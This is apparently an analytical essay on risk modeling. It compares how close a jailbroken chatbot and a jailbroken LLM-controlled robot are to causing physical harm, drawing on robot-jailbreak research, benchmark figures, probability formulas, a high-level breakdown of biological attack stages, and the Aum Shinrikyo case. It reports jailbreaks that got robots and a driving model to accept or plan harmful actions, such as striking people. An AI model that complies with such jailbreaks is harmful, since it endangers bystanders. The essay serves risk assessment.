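# Causal distance between a jailbroken output and physical harm

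## The claim that robot jailbreaks are closer to harm

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model do something its safety training taught it to refuse, such as giving bomb-making instructions. Most research on jailbreaks concerns large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. More recently, companies have connected LLMs to robots so that people can steer the machines by talking to them. A jailbreak of such a system can produce motion as well as text. Whether that makes it more dangerous than a jailbroken chatbot depends in part on causal distance, which is how much must still go right for the attacker after the jailbreak before someone is injured.

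Suppose one attacker jailbreaks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon that could kill many people. To hurt anyone, the attacker must still obtain what the weapon needs, make it and use it, without giving up or getting caught. A second attacker, in a building with a robot that takes spoken instructions, jailbreaks it into accepting an order to strike someone nearby. The robot starts to move at once, without any further action by the attacker.

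The jailbroken robot is plainly closer to harm in some sense, but it is harder to say what that sense is and whether it makes the robot the greater worry.

### How an instruction reaches the motors

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) describes how an LLM-controlled robot usually works. A language model turns a person's spoken or typed request into a plan or a few lines of code. The code can call only on the robot's command interface, which is a fixed set of commands. On the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog, there were 24 commands, such as walking forward, sitting down and taking a picture. A controller, which is conventional software that does not process the conversation, converts each command into signals for the motors. The robot's sensor readings go back to the language model, which can revise its plan.

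The language model never drives a motor itself. On the Jackal, a wheeled robot that Robey and colleagues also tested, the model could not adjust the sensors, bypass the command interface or alter the control software underneath. A jailbreak therefore gives the attacker only the commands on the menu. Those were still enough for every harmful action the researchers tried on the robot dog, because whether a command is harmful depends on the surroundings. Robey and colleagues point out that a command to walk forward does no harm in an empty room but may do some if a person is in the way. An engineer cannot make the robot safe by deleting the dangerous commands, since hardly any are dangerous in themselves. After a jailbreak, harm still requires the controller to carry out the command, someone to be in the path and fail to step aside, and the contact to be hard enough to hurt.

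Research on chatbots measures an earlier step in the causal chain. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight models requests from eleven hazard categories, including indiscriminate weapons, first plainly and then inside known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers, defined as text that violates a written standard, rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, and weapons requests showed one of the largest increases. Maple and colleagues distinguish the hazard, which is the harmful outcome a request concerns, from the attack, which is the method of getting the model to comply. They leave tool-using systems out of this release. Their figures show how often the first of the two attackers obtains the text, but a benchmark of this design cannot measure how often anyone gets beyond the text toward physical harm.

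### What the robot researchers claimed

In October 2024, after experiments in which their jailbreaks often had a 100 percent success rate, Robey and colleagues wrote that their results reveal that "the risks of jailbroken LLMs extend far beyond text generation", because a jailbroken robot could do physical damage. In Choi's magazine report on the work, *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, Hamed Hassani, one of the researchers, said that jailbreaking a robot could prove "far more alarming" than jailbreaking a chatbot. In the same report, Amin Karbasi, a computer scientist not involved in the study, spoke of a "serious, tangible threat".

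The claim combines two ideas. The first is that an attacker who wants to hurt a person is more likely to do so by jailbreaking a robot than by jailbreaking a chatbot. The second is that the harm is more severe. The paper by Robey and colleagues contains wording for both. They observe that robots, unlike agents that work on the web, can directly cause harm in the physical world, which is a point about how few steps separate the model from the injury. They also write that robotic actions could cause "significantly more harm in the physical world", which seems to be about severity, although the phrase may mean only that text does no physical harm by itself.

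The first thought can be true while the second is false. A harm ceiling is the largest harm that one successful attack of a given kind could plausibly do. A robot dog that walks into someone can bruise them or knock them over, and at the top of a staircase it might kill them. A successful attack with a mass-casualty weapon could kill a great many people. The harm ceiling for robot attacks would stay the same even if nearly all of them succeeded and nearly every weapons attempt failed.

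The ceiling on harm varies with the machine. Robey's online companion piece to the paper, *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog*, describes a commercial relative of the Go2 that carries a flamethrower with a reach of about 30 feet. The paper's tests included a driving model that produced plans for running into pedestrians, though it worked from short video clips and was not attached to a car. A vehicle in a crowded street has a much higher ceiling than a robot dog in an office. An assessor has to determine the ceiling for each robot from its weight, load and surroundings.

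Robey and colleagues say that the technology does not pose a truly catastrophic risk "yet", for two reasons. The three systems lacked the situational awareness and reasoning to carry out harmful actions without targeted prompting and a suitable setting, and the attacker needed physical access to the two physical robots. The first reason concerns systems built on models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. It weakens as models improve, while the need for physical access does not depend on the model.

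Causal distance starts at the jailbreak, so it leaves out the earlier step of getting physical access to the robot. Anyone with an internet connection can reach a chatbot, but few people may ever be in a position to jailbreak a particular robot, even if it would be very close to harm once jailbroken.

The paper hedges its claim about likelihood, calling the worry that publishing such findings could enable physical harm "perhaps stronger" for robots than for chatbots. Robey omits the "perhaps" in his companion piece. He also says that a targeted internet search can turn up most of what chatbot jailbreaks elicit. If that holds for weapons-related text, an attacker who jailbreaks a chatbot to get it gains rather little and still has many steps to take before causing harm. But Robey made this general remark in 2024 without measurements to support it, so an assessor should not apply it to later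 models or specialised knowledge without checking it.

### Why a count of steps will not do

A causal chain is the ordered series of steps that must all succeed for a jailbroken output to lead to an injury. Counting these steps is the simplest way to measure causal distance, but it is a poor one. It is probably the reasoning behind the intuition that robot jailbreaks are closer to harm, since the chain is short in the robot case and long in the weapons case.

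Counting the steps between an output and physical harm can mislead, partly because steps differ so much in difficulty. Suppose a hypothetical chain has five steps, each with a 90% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have succeeded. An attacker would complete it about 59% of the time. If another chain has only two steps, one with a 90% chance of success and one with a 1% chance, an attacker would complete it less than 1% of the time. A count of steps would wrongly rank the second chain as closer to harm.

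The number of steps also depends on how finely an analyst divides the process. "The robot obeys" can be one step or four: the language model writes the command, the interface accepts it, the controller executes it, and the motors turn. Step probabilities avoid this problem, provided each is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. If an analyst splits one step into two, the two new probabilities multiply to give the old one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which sets out a risk model for AI misuse, defines its stage probabilities this way and notes that their product is then exact.

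A list with one entry for each stage of an attack also suggests only one way through each stage, but an attacker who fails by one route may try another. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that a single small probability understates the attacker's chances at the acquisition and delivery stages of a biological attack, where one route can substitute for another. This error makes weapons attacks look less likely than they are, which biases a comparison towards the claim that robots are the likelier source of harm.

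The same work argues that even very large help from a chatbot with the informational stages may hardly raise the overall probability of success, because every stage must succeed and the physical stages remain very unlikely to. Counting steps makes a model that removes an easy step of reading look as helpful as one that removes a hard step of making something.

Causal distance is how much must still go right for the attacker after the jailbreak, measured by the probability of each remaining step, the time required and the further human decisions involved. If attackers often give up or attract attention during a plan that takes months, a good estimate of the step probabilities already reflects this, and an assessor who marks the plan down again for its length counts the same thing twice. Time and decisions still belong in the measure because they show where a low probability comes from and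 who could lower it further. Two chains of events could have the same overall probability but leave very different opportunities for others to intervene. A weapons attempt that depends on several more choices by the attacker, and perhaps on a supplier's willingness to sell, gives other people chances to notice and step in. When a robot is already moving towards someone, a bystander has a moment at best, so whatever prevents the injury has to be in place beforehand.

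### Probability and responsibility

The emphasis on human decisions can be confused with a different idea, that a later person's free choice breaks the causal link between an earlier person's act and the harm. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out a well-known legal version of this idea in *Causation in the Law* (1959; second edition 1985). They held that a free, informed and voluntary human act normally counts as the cause of what follows from it, unless another such act or an abnormal coincidence intervenes. If one does, the earlier act becomes only a background condition.

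*Causing trouble* (2007), a legal commentary, describes *R v Kennedy*, a 2007 case in which the House of Lords relied on this principle. Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin and handed the syringe to a man who injected himself and died. The court held that the man had made a voluntary and informed decision and that Kennedy had not caused his death. It quoted the jurist Glanville Williams, who accepted that urging someone to act may make the act very much more likely but denied that it causes the act. Honoré makes a similar concession in the 2005 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. In Honoré's example, someone wrongfully blocks a path, so a walker has to go round by a canal, where a passer-by throws the walker in. The obstruction made injury more likely, yet it would be natural to attribute the injury to the passer-by.

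These are judgments about whom to hold responsible, and an estimate of probability has to stay clear of them. A user's decision to go on and make a weapon may relieve the chatbot's developer of responsibility as a cause. It does not set the probability of that decision to zero. In the robot case the free decision comes earlier, with the jailbreak itself, but it still stands between the manufacturer and the injury. On Hart and Honoré's account the attacker might well be the cause in both cases, however different the chances of injury. (Actual liability reaches wider, since the law also punishes accomplices and sometimes makes people answer for risks they did not themselves bring about.)

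A causal chain can also extend over considerable space and time and still count as direct in law. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the examples of poisoned candy sent a great distance and a bomb that lies buried for years before it explodes. It also reports the objection that Hart and Honoré's account recognises only sudden breaks, while causation in the law also fades gradually. A measure of causal distance has to capture gradual differences, which is another reason not to use the legal test.

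### The questions in order

An assessor who wants to compare the two cases has to answer the following, and the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. What counts as one attempt, and from what event does the assessor count? A count that starts at the jailbreak leaves out the work of reaching the robot.
2. Which steps remain after the jailbreak in each case, and which of them have more than one route?
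3. How likely is each step in the weapons case, given the steps before it, and how much does the model's help change that?
4. How often does a harmful instruction become robot motion, and how often does the motion injure someone?
5. How much harm does a successful attack of each kind do on average, and where is its ceiling?
6. If the robot attack is likelier to injure someone, does it still come out ahead once the assessor multiplies each probability by the size of the harm?

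## Choosing what counts as an attack and calculating its chance of harm

A probability of harm "per attack" means little until the assessor defines an attack. This involves deciding where the count starts and ends, and whether to estimate all the harm that follows or only the harm that would not have happened without the model. The calculation is then mostly multiplication, but one common shortcut can make the answer wrong by a factor of more than a hundred.

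### The starting event

Engineers who study rare accidents use event tree analysis to work forward from an initiating event, such as a loss of coolant in a reactor, to each possible outcome, and fault tree analysis to work back from an outcome to everything that could have produced it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both methods to a reactor safety study that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. A comparison of jailbreaks is naturally an event tree, since it concerns what follows from a model's output. The initiating event could be a prompt, a successful jailbreak, or the first act of someone who has decided to hurt people.

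Prompts are the easiest to count, and jailbreak researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of trials that meet the experimenters' criterion of success. In the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, a trial was a single message with no follow-up. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests, possibly because they refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. A real attacker who met a refusal could try again, so converting a rate per prompt into a rate per attacker requires knowing how many prompts an attacker sends.

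The choice between the other two starting events can greatly change the comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people set out to injure someone with a robot. Twenty get access to a robot that takes spoken instructions, 18 of them jailbreak it, and 30% of those jailbreaks lead to an injury. Another 1,000 people set out to make a weapon with a chatbot's help. All of them have access to a chatbot, 500 jailbreak it, and 0.1% of those jailbreaks lead to an injury.

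The robot attack is 300 times as likely as the weapons attack to cause injury if the assessor starts at the jailbreak (0.3 against 0.001), and about 11 times as likely if the assessor starts at the first act (0.0054 against 0.0005). An assessor who starts at the jailbreak for robots and at the first act for weapons will get a ratio of 600, even though the attacks are the same. This mistake is easy to make because robot experiments begin with the researcher already at the controls, while studies of terrorism tend to begin with a population of possible attackers.

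The total number of injuries doesn't depend on the starting event, as long as the assessor counts attempts from the same event as the probability. A thousand first acts at 0.0054 each and 18 jailbreaks at 0.3 each both give 5.4 injuries. Aviation has an agreed unit for counting, the flight hour, but there is no similar agreed unit for jailbreaks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the US requirement that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

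The best starting event for comparing chatbots with robots is probably a successful jailbreak by someone who intends harm. Causal distance also starts at the jailbreak, and this choice excludes jailbreaks by researchers and curious users. The assessor should then state separately how likely an attacker is to jailbreak the system.

### The end event

The end event could be an injury, a death or mass casualties, and this choice alone can determine how attacks rank. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, treats a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. An attack with an office robot has almost no chance of causing 50 casualties, but it may have a good chance of injuring one person.

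Both sides must use the same end event here too. One injured person is a workable minimum, with the size of the harm handled by a separate term in the calculation. That term must then be the average over all successes, including the small ones. If 95 of 100 successful weapons attacks injured two people each and the other five injured 1,000 each, the average would be about 52 people. Multiplying the probability of any injury by 1,000 would overstate the expected harm nearly twentyfold.

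A count of casualties also gives a sprained wrist the same weight as a death, so the assessor needs either separate counts or explicit weights. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses casualties for biological attacks and dollars for cyberattacks. To convert between them, it uses the value of a statistical life, the sum that government agencies use when they weigh safety spending against deaths avoided. The paper favors leaving biological harm in casualties because the conversion adds another number for people to dispute.

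### Absolute risk or uplift

Some weapons attempts would go ahead without a chatbot, and a few might succeed. Absolute risk includes these attempts. Uplift is how much better a person does with a model than without it, so a risk estimate based on uplift counts only the harm the model adds.

Absolute and relative risk can give very different impressions of the same finding. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the yearly probability that an individual or very small group would cause an epidemic. His baseline was 0.15%. His estimate rose to about 1.0% in a scenario where an AI system made another 10% of science and engineering graduates able to do the laboratory work and also helped attackers plan, with no new safeguards in place. The risk is nearly seven times as high, but there would still be no such epidemic in about 99 years out of 100.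 Readers therefore need both absolute figures as well as the ratio between them. The ranges around the estimates are very wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% for the baseline and from 0.15% to 13% for the AI scenario.

Uplift needs a stated baseline, and developers do not all choose the same one. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, OpenAI measures biological assistance to novices against the tools available in 2021.

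A robot attack has a baseline too, though it is easier to overlook. An attacker in the same room as the intended victim could throw a punch instead. If the attacker would have done so without the robot, the robot adds little harm, however likely it was to injure someone. It adds more if it lets the attacker act from a distance, avoid suspicion or hit harder. Comparing the uplift from a chatbot with the absolute risk from a robot is therefore inconsistent, because only the robot's figure includes harm that would have happened anyway. An assessor can use a fault tree to work backwards from the injury and find the ways of causing it that involve no AI.

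### The basic formula

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives the expected harm from one kind of attack in a year as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of independent attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm when one does. Forty attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success and an average of two injuries per success, give an expected four injuries a year. Without N, the formula gives the expected harm of a single attempt, P × h. Murray and colleagues split N further into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year, which helps because a model could draw in new attackers or let the existing ones try more often.

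The added harm from AI is the difference between two such products:

ΔE[H] = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

The subscript 1 marks values with the model, and 0 marks values without it. This notation requires the assessor to specify which term the model changes. A chatbot that made weapons attempts more common but no more likely to succeed would raise N but not P, and a study that measured only participants' success would miss this effect.

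If an attack has k steps and all of them must succeed, then

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where each p is a step probability, conditional on the earlier steps. Engineers call this arrangement an AND gate. Length alone decides nothing: six steps with a 0.9 chance each give 0.53, while two steps with a 0.1 chance each give 0.01. Six equal steps would be as unlikely as those two only if the chance at each fell to about 0.46.

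### Substitutable routes and repeated tries

Engineers call a step with more than one route an OR gate. It fails only if every route fails, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* multiplies the chances of failure and subtracts the result from 1:

p = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₘ)

Here each r is the chance that one route works. Two routes with a 0.3 chance each give 0.51.

The formula assumes that the attacker can try every route and that the routes fail independently. An attacker with money for only one route has a 0.3 chance, as does an attacker whose two routes fail for the same reason, such as lacking a skill that both require. The true figure for two routes therefore often lies between 0.3 and 0.51. Where it falls depends on what the routes have in common, which an assessor can sometimes find out.

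Repeated tries follow the same logic. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Ten independent tries with a 0.1 chance of success each give a 0.65 chance of at least one success, and a hundred tries with a 0.01 chance each give 0.63. Many tries can make up for a low chance of success when each try takes little effort, as it does for someone typing prompts into a chatbot.

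Repeated tries are often not independent either. Suppose a jailbreak always works on half of all robots and never works on the other half. The average success rate is 0.5, so the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success within ten tries. But an attacker who keeps trying the same robot has a 50% chance, however many tries he makes. The formula can also underestimate the chance of success, because people learn from failure and the tenth try may be much better than the first.

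Each try may also risk getting the attacker stopped. If each try has a 10% chance of success and a 10% chance of getting the attacker stopped for good, the chance of success within ten tries is about 45%, compared with 65% without that risk, and more tries can never raise it above 50%. This probably affects the physical steps much more than the jailbreak, because a refused prompt may go unnoticed, while a robot that lunges at someone and misses will alert everyone in the room.

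Retries matter most at the hardest step. An attacker who raises the chance of a successful jailbreak from 0.5 to nearly 1 by retrying at most doubles the chance of harm. If a later step has a one in a thousand chance of success, retrying the jailbreak doesn't change that. The assessor also has to avoid counting retries twice. If P already includes ten tries by one person, those tries count as one attempt in N.

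### Attackers who differ in skill

Multiplying step probabilities gives the right answer only if each probability applies to the people who reach that step. In practice, an assessor often has each step's average probability over everyone, and multiplying those averages can give a badly wrong answer.

In a hypothetical attack with six steps, 90% of attackers are unskilled and pass each step with probability 0.2. The other 10% are skilled and pass each step with probability 0.9. The average chance of passing any one step is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.27. Six steps at 0.27 give a success rate of about 0.04%.

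The true rate is about 5.3%, or 137 times the product of the averages. An unskilled attacker has a 0.2⁶ chance of passing all six steps, about six in 100,000, which adds almost nothing to the rate. A skilled attacker has a 0.9⁶ chance, or 0.53, and since a tenth of attackers are skilled, they add 0.053. Multiplying the averages gives too low a rate because it ignores the correlation between steps. An attacker who passes one step is more likely to be skilled, and therefore more likely to pass the next.

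The conditional probabilities show what happens along the way:

| Step | Skilled share of those who reach it | Chance that they pass it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.43 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.68 |
| 4 | 91% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 98% | 0.88 |
| 6 | nearly 100% | 0.90 |

The early steps remove most of the unskilled attackers, so those who reach the later steps are much more skilled than average. Multiplying the values in the last column gives the correct 5.3%.

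An assessor is unlikely to find the figures in that last column in published data. A trial that recruits new volunteers for the fourth stage of a process measures how often those volunteers pass it, which in this example would be 0.27, while people who had completed the first three stages would pass at a rate of 0.84. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* handles this dependence between stages differently in its biological and cyber models. The biological model sets separate probabilities for each class of attacker, because a team with the practical laboratory skill to pass one stage is more likely to pass the next. The cyber model uses the same probabilities for every class of attacker, and the paper acknowledges that this model neglects correlation between stages.

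The error also grows with the length of the chain. For the same mixture of attackers and only two steps, the true rate is 11.7% and the product of averages is 7.3%, which is too low by a factor of 1.6. Using averages for both chains therefore makes the long weapons chain look much less likely than it is, and the short robot chain only slightly less likely. This biases the comparison towards finding that robots are the likelier danger.

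Righetti's model avoids some of this by separating people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science and engineering, and everyone else. In his baseline, the first group is by far the most likely to be able to do the laboratory work (about 20%, against 1% and 0.1%), and he also assumes that they are the most likely to try. Fewer than one in a thousand of the people he considers are in this group, but his central estimates imply that it includes about half of those who could do the work and would try, before accounting for any who are stopped. If he had treated everyone as an average person instead, the expected number of capable attackers would have been less than a third as large.

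### How the number of steps changes the likely attacker

If skilled attackers are rare but much more likely to succeed, it is not obvious whether an assessor should expect to see skilled or less skilled attackers. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a simple model of biological attacks to answer this.

They first give each actor a level of power, x, which stands for resources and ability. The chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. It is near zero for weak actors, climbs steeply around some level of difficulty, x₀, and flattens out near 1 for strong ones. A standard way to write such a curve, with the hyperbolic tangent function that Sandberg and Nelson use, is

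p(x) = ½ [1 + tanh(g(x − x₀))]

An actor whose power equals a step's difficulty has an even chance of completing it, and g determines how sharply the chance rises around that point. All the steps must succeed, and they are independent for an actor of given power, so the chance of completing an attack with k equally hard steps is p(x)ᵏ.

Power follows a power law, so the number of actors falls steeply as power rises. In one such distribution, actors with twice the power are a quarter as common. The likely perpetrator is at the level of power where the number of actors multiplied by their chance of completing every step is largest.

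Suppose, in a simplified version with two groups, that 1,000 weak actors pass each step with probability 0.2, one strong actor passes each with probability 0.95, and everyone tries once. With three steps, the expected number of successes is 8 for the weak group and 0.86 for the strong actor, so a successful attack would more likely come from the weak group. With six steps, the figures are 0.064 and 0.74, and the strong actor would be the most likely source. Each additional step cuts the weak group's expected successes by 80% and the strong actor's by 5%, so the strong actor's exceed the weak group's from five steps onward.

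The full model behaves the same way. In *Who Should We Fear More*, the expected perpetrator of a biological attack is highly powered, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become more likely perpetrators than stronger ones. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one has the most influence on who can succeed.

This suggests that robot and chatbot jailbreaks may have different typical attackers. If few steps remain after a robot jailbreak and none is very hard, most successful attackers will probably be ordinary people with access to a robot. The few who complete the long chain of steps to a weapon are likely to be well resourced and may have had little need for a jailbroken chatbot. The larger worry is that chatbots could make some of those steps so easy that the chain becomes effectively short and many more people could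 complete it.

Montague, in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, objects that the steps differ greatly in difficulty. In his view, one late stage, testing how a new biological agent behaves outside the laboratory, is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the stages before it. He concludes that only a well-resourced group acting deliberately could develop an agent with catastrophic effects, and that governments should concentrate on detecting such groups' programmes instead of restricting access for many people. He also argues that AI cannot remove the obstacle, because the missing information has to come from the real world.

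Montague presents this as overturning Sandberg and Nelson, who, as he reads them, said that weak actors as a group pose most of the danger. In their abstract, they say nearly the opposite, and they also find that the hardest step is important. Suppose that one step in the three-step example above has a one-in-a-million chance of success for each weak actor and a 50% chance for the strong one. The weak group's expected successes fall from 8 to 0.00004, while the strong actor's fall only to 0.45. If Montague is right about the facts, his conclusion already follows from Sandberg and Nelson's model.

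His factual claims are harder to judge. He offers the model because empirical data are lacking, and he supports his difficulty figures with argument rather than measurement. The argument also covers only new, self-spreading agents that could do harm on a global scale. An attack that killed 20 people would not need to pass his hardest step. His objection is therefore strongest if the end event is a global catastrophe, and much weaker if it is a single death.

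### From the formula to an estimate

Murray and colleagues set out a six-step method for putting numbers into a model of this kind. The assessor first chooses scenarios, each with a particular kind of attacker, target and means of attack. This reduces the correlation problem, since attackers within a scenario are more alike than attackers in general. The second step is to break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of each stage and the damage from a success. The third is to estimate all of these for attackers who use little or no AI.

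The assessor then accounts for the model by picking indicators of what it can do, such as benchmark scores, and asking experts how a given score would change each quantity. The experts give a most likely value and a range, which the assessor converts into a probability distribution. Finally, a computer runs a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing a value from every distribution and combining the values into an estimate of the risk. The result is a range of possible risks rather than a single figure.

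Murray and colleagues developed the method on cyberattacks, for which assessors have a long record of incidents. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies it to nine scenarios. Even with that record, the estimates of uplift depend heavily on judgement. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that nine experts took part in the formal elicitation, which covered one scenario. Language models also produced estimates, and a single expert checked those for implausible values.

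*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies the method to biological attacks but gives no value for N or h. It notes that sophisticated attempts are so rare that N is effectively zero, that nobody has observed a complete modern attack from which to estimate P, and that h is a hypothetical number of casualties. Experts can estimate all three, but nobody can check their estimates against outcomes.

Correlation also matters when the assessor is uncertain about the attackers' skill. Suppose an assessor believes that all attackers are alike but does not know how good they are. The assessor gives a 90% chance that they pass each of six steps with probability 0.2, and a 10% chance that they pass each with probability 0.9. The expected chance of success is again 5.3%, by the same arithmetic. A simulation that drew a separate value for each step would give 0.04%, because it would treat a mistake about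 one step as unrelated to a mistake about the next. Jackson and colleagues recommend considering Bayesian networks, which represent such dependencies explicitly, but warn that experts find it difficult to supply well-calibrated numbers for them. It is simpler to run the whole calculation once for each view of the attackers' skill and weight the results by how credible each view is.

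## The steps from weapons-related text to an attack

The number of steps between weapons-related text and an injury depends on the weapon. Biological weapons have the longest causal chain of those considered here, and analysts have described it in the most detail.

### What blocks each stage of a biological attack

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* divides a biological attack into six stages, adapted mainly from OpenAI's five-stage list, and names the main barrier at each.

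| Stage | What it involves | Main barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Choosing a weapon and planning the attack | Information |
| Acquisition | Obtaining what the weapon requires | Physical access and screening by suppliers |
| Enhancement | Making the agent more harmful | Tacit knowledge |
| Formulation | Turning the agent into a usable weapon | Tacit knowledge |
| Delivery | Exposing people to it | Physical and operational difficulty |
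| Evasion | Avoiding checks, detection and identification | Institutions |

Tacit knowledge is practical skill learned by doing, which written instructions convey poorly. An experienced laboratory worker may see at a glance that something has gone wrong but be unable to explain how they knew.

Lack of information is the main barrier only at ideation, though it also matters for parts of enhancement. Text from a jailbroken chatbot therefore helps most directly with ideation, which was probably already among the easiest stages. In *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a policy study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Batalis (2024) points out that much of the scientific information a chatbot offers is already in published papers, laboratory guides and online videos. She adds that a chatbot may still appeal to non-experts because it seems easier to use.

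Batalis diagrams the path to biological harm with a dashed line where planning becomes physical work. Before the line, the attacker forms the idea, gathers information and perhaps designs changes to the agent, none of which can infect anyone. After it, the attacker obtains materials, produces the agent, makes it into a weapon and releases it. If an assessor applies this line to the six stages, ideation falls before it, and acquisition, formulation and delivery fall after it. Enhancement falls on both sides because it involves both design and laboratory work.

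A model that only produces text can help with planning and advise on the physical steps, but a person has to carry those steps out. Batalis also notes that real projects backtrack and repeat steps, so an attacker may come back to the chatbot with a problem halfway through production. The attacker would then need the jailbreak to work several times, possibly over months, and each return gives the developer another chance to refuse the request or notice the misuse.

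Some attacks don't require all six steps in the table. An attacker who uses a known agent unchanged can skip enhancement, which Batalis marks as optional at the design step. If an assessor still multiplies in a probability of 0.1 for enhancement, the result for that attacker is ten times too low. Evasion is listed last, but part of it runs alongside the other steps, because an attacker has to avoid being stopped before the release. After the release, an attacker who expects to die or doesn't mind prison has no need to avoid identification, and health authorities who detect an outbreak early reduce the harm without preventing the attack.

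### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-documented attempt by a non-state group to complete these steps was by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, calls the cult's biological weapons programme the most extensive non-state one discovered so far. He draws on *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and he worked on the study's early stages. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the research team, which interviewed cult members in prison.

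The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, controlled some two dozen properties there, and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine before doing doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Few people who jailbreak a chatbot will have comparable resources.

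The biological work began in 1990, stopped later that year and resumed in 1992. Danzig's team estimated that the cult produced about 450 tonnes of its first preparation, which members sprayed from trucks near the Japanese parliament, an airport and two US naval bases. Nobody appears to have fallen ill. One member reportedly fell into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms. In 1993 the cult released a different agent in Tokyo, again with no known human casualties.

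Bleek thinks the most likely explanation in both cases is that the cult never obtained a strain capable of causing harm. If so, it failed at acquisition or soon after, at the start of the physical work. He also argues that the cult would probably have failed later even with the right strain, because it would have struggled to grow it, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it, and its crude equipment would have reached few other people. These are reasonable inferences, but the cult never reached the later stages with a working agent, so we can't observe directly from its history how likely those stages are to succeed once the earlier ones have.

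Aum pursued chemical weapons alongside biological ones and eventually in place of them. Most of the cult's attempts to assassinate individuals with chemical agents failed, and only one, in Osaka in December 1994, is known to have killed its target. But the cult made enough of one nerve agent to kill and injure people on several occasions, and in March 1995 it released that agent on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

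The cult therefore failed with biological weapons but succeeded with chemical ones under the same leaders, with the same money and in much the same years. Danzig's explanation, quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), is that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while someone with suitable training in chemistry can follow a recipe. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, decided instead that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

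Few historical comparisons are closer to an experiment, but this one covers only one group. Bleek attributes the biological failure as much to the cult's bungling as to the difficulty of the task and warns that others may be less inept. Aum also kept trying after repeated failures, and that persistence might have helped a more competent group.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), made the fullest case that tacit knowledge is a main barrier to biological weapons. They studied how people in laboratories and past weapons programmes did the work, and argued that written protocols and good equipment are not enough to produce results. People learn the skill by working beside someone who already has it. A team holds much of that skill collectively and can lose it when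 members leave or when secrecy keeps them apart. On this view, a lone attacker with excellent instructions is worse placed than state programmes that also had large staffs and years of funding, and still struggled.

If that is right, a jailbroken chatbot mostly helps with something that was never the attacker's main problem. Aum's history partly fits the argument. Bleek writes that the head of the programme, whose doctoral work was on viruses, lacked tacit knowledge of handling bacteria. But the cult also faced an institutional barrier, because it avoided legitimate suppliers, presumably for fear that someone could trace the purchase, and its members were impatient with technical problems. It is unclear from this case how much each of these contributed to the failure.

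Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey challenged the premise in *Contemporary AI Foundation Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), arguing that people can put much of the supposedly tacit skill into words. They cite people who completed difficult technical tasks without formal training, including Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who made his own explosives in 2011. They also report that AI models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus in the laboratory.

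Breivik is an awkward example for a claim about biology. Bleek notes that Breivik's manifesto also advocated biological weapons, but that no evidence has emerged that he obtained or could produce the agent he discussed. The laboratory guidance is more relevant evidence, though its weight depends on which kind of tacit knowledge holds attackers back. Some skills are unwritten only because nobody bothered to record them, and a model trained on a great deal of scientific text may well be able to supply those. Others may take practice however good the instructions are. Accurate guidance from a model shows that the first kind of barrier is falling, but only trials with people in laboratories can test whether a novice who followed the guidance would succeed.

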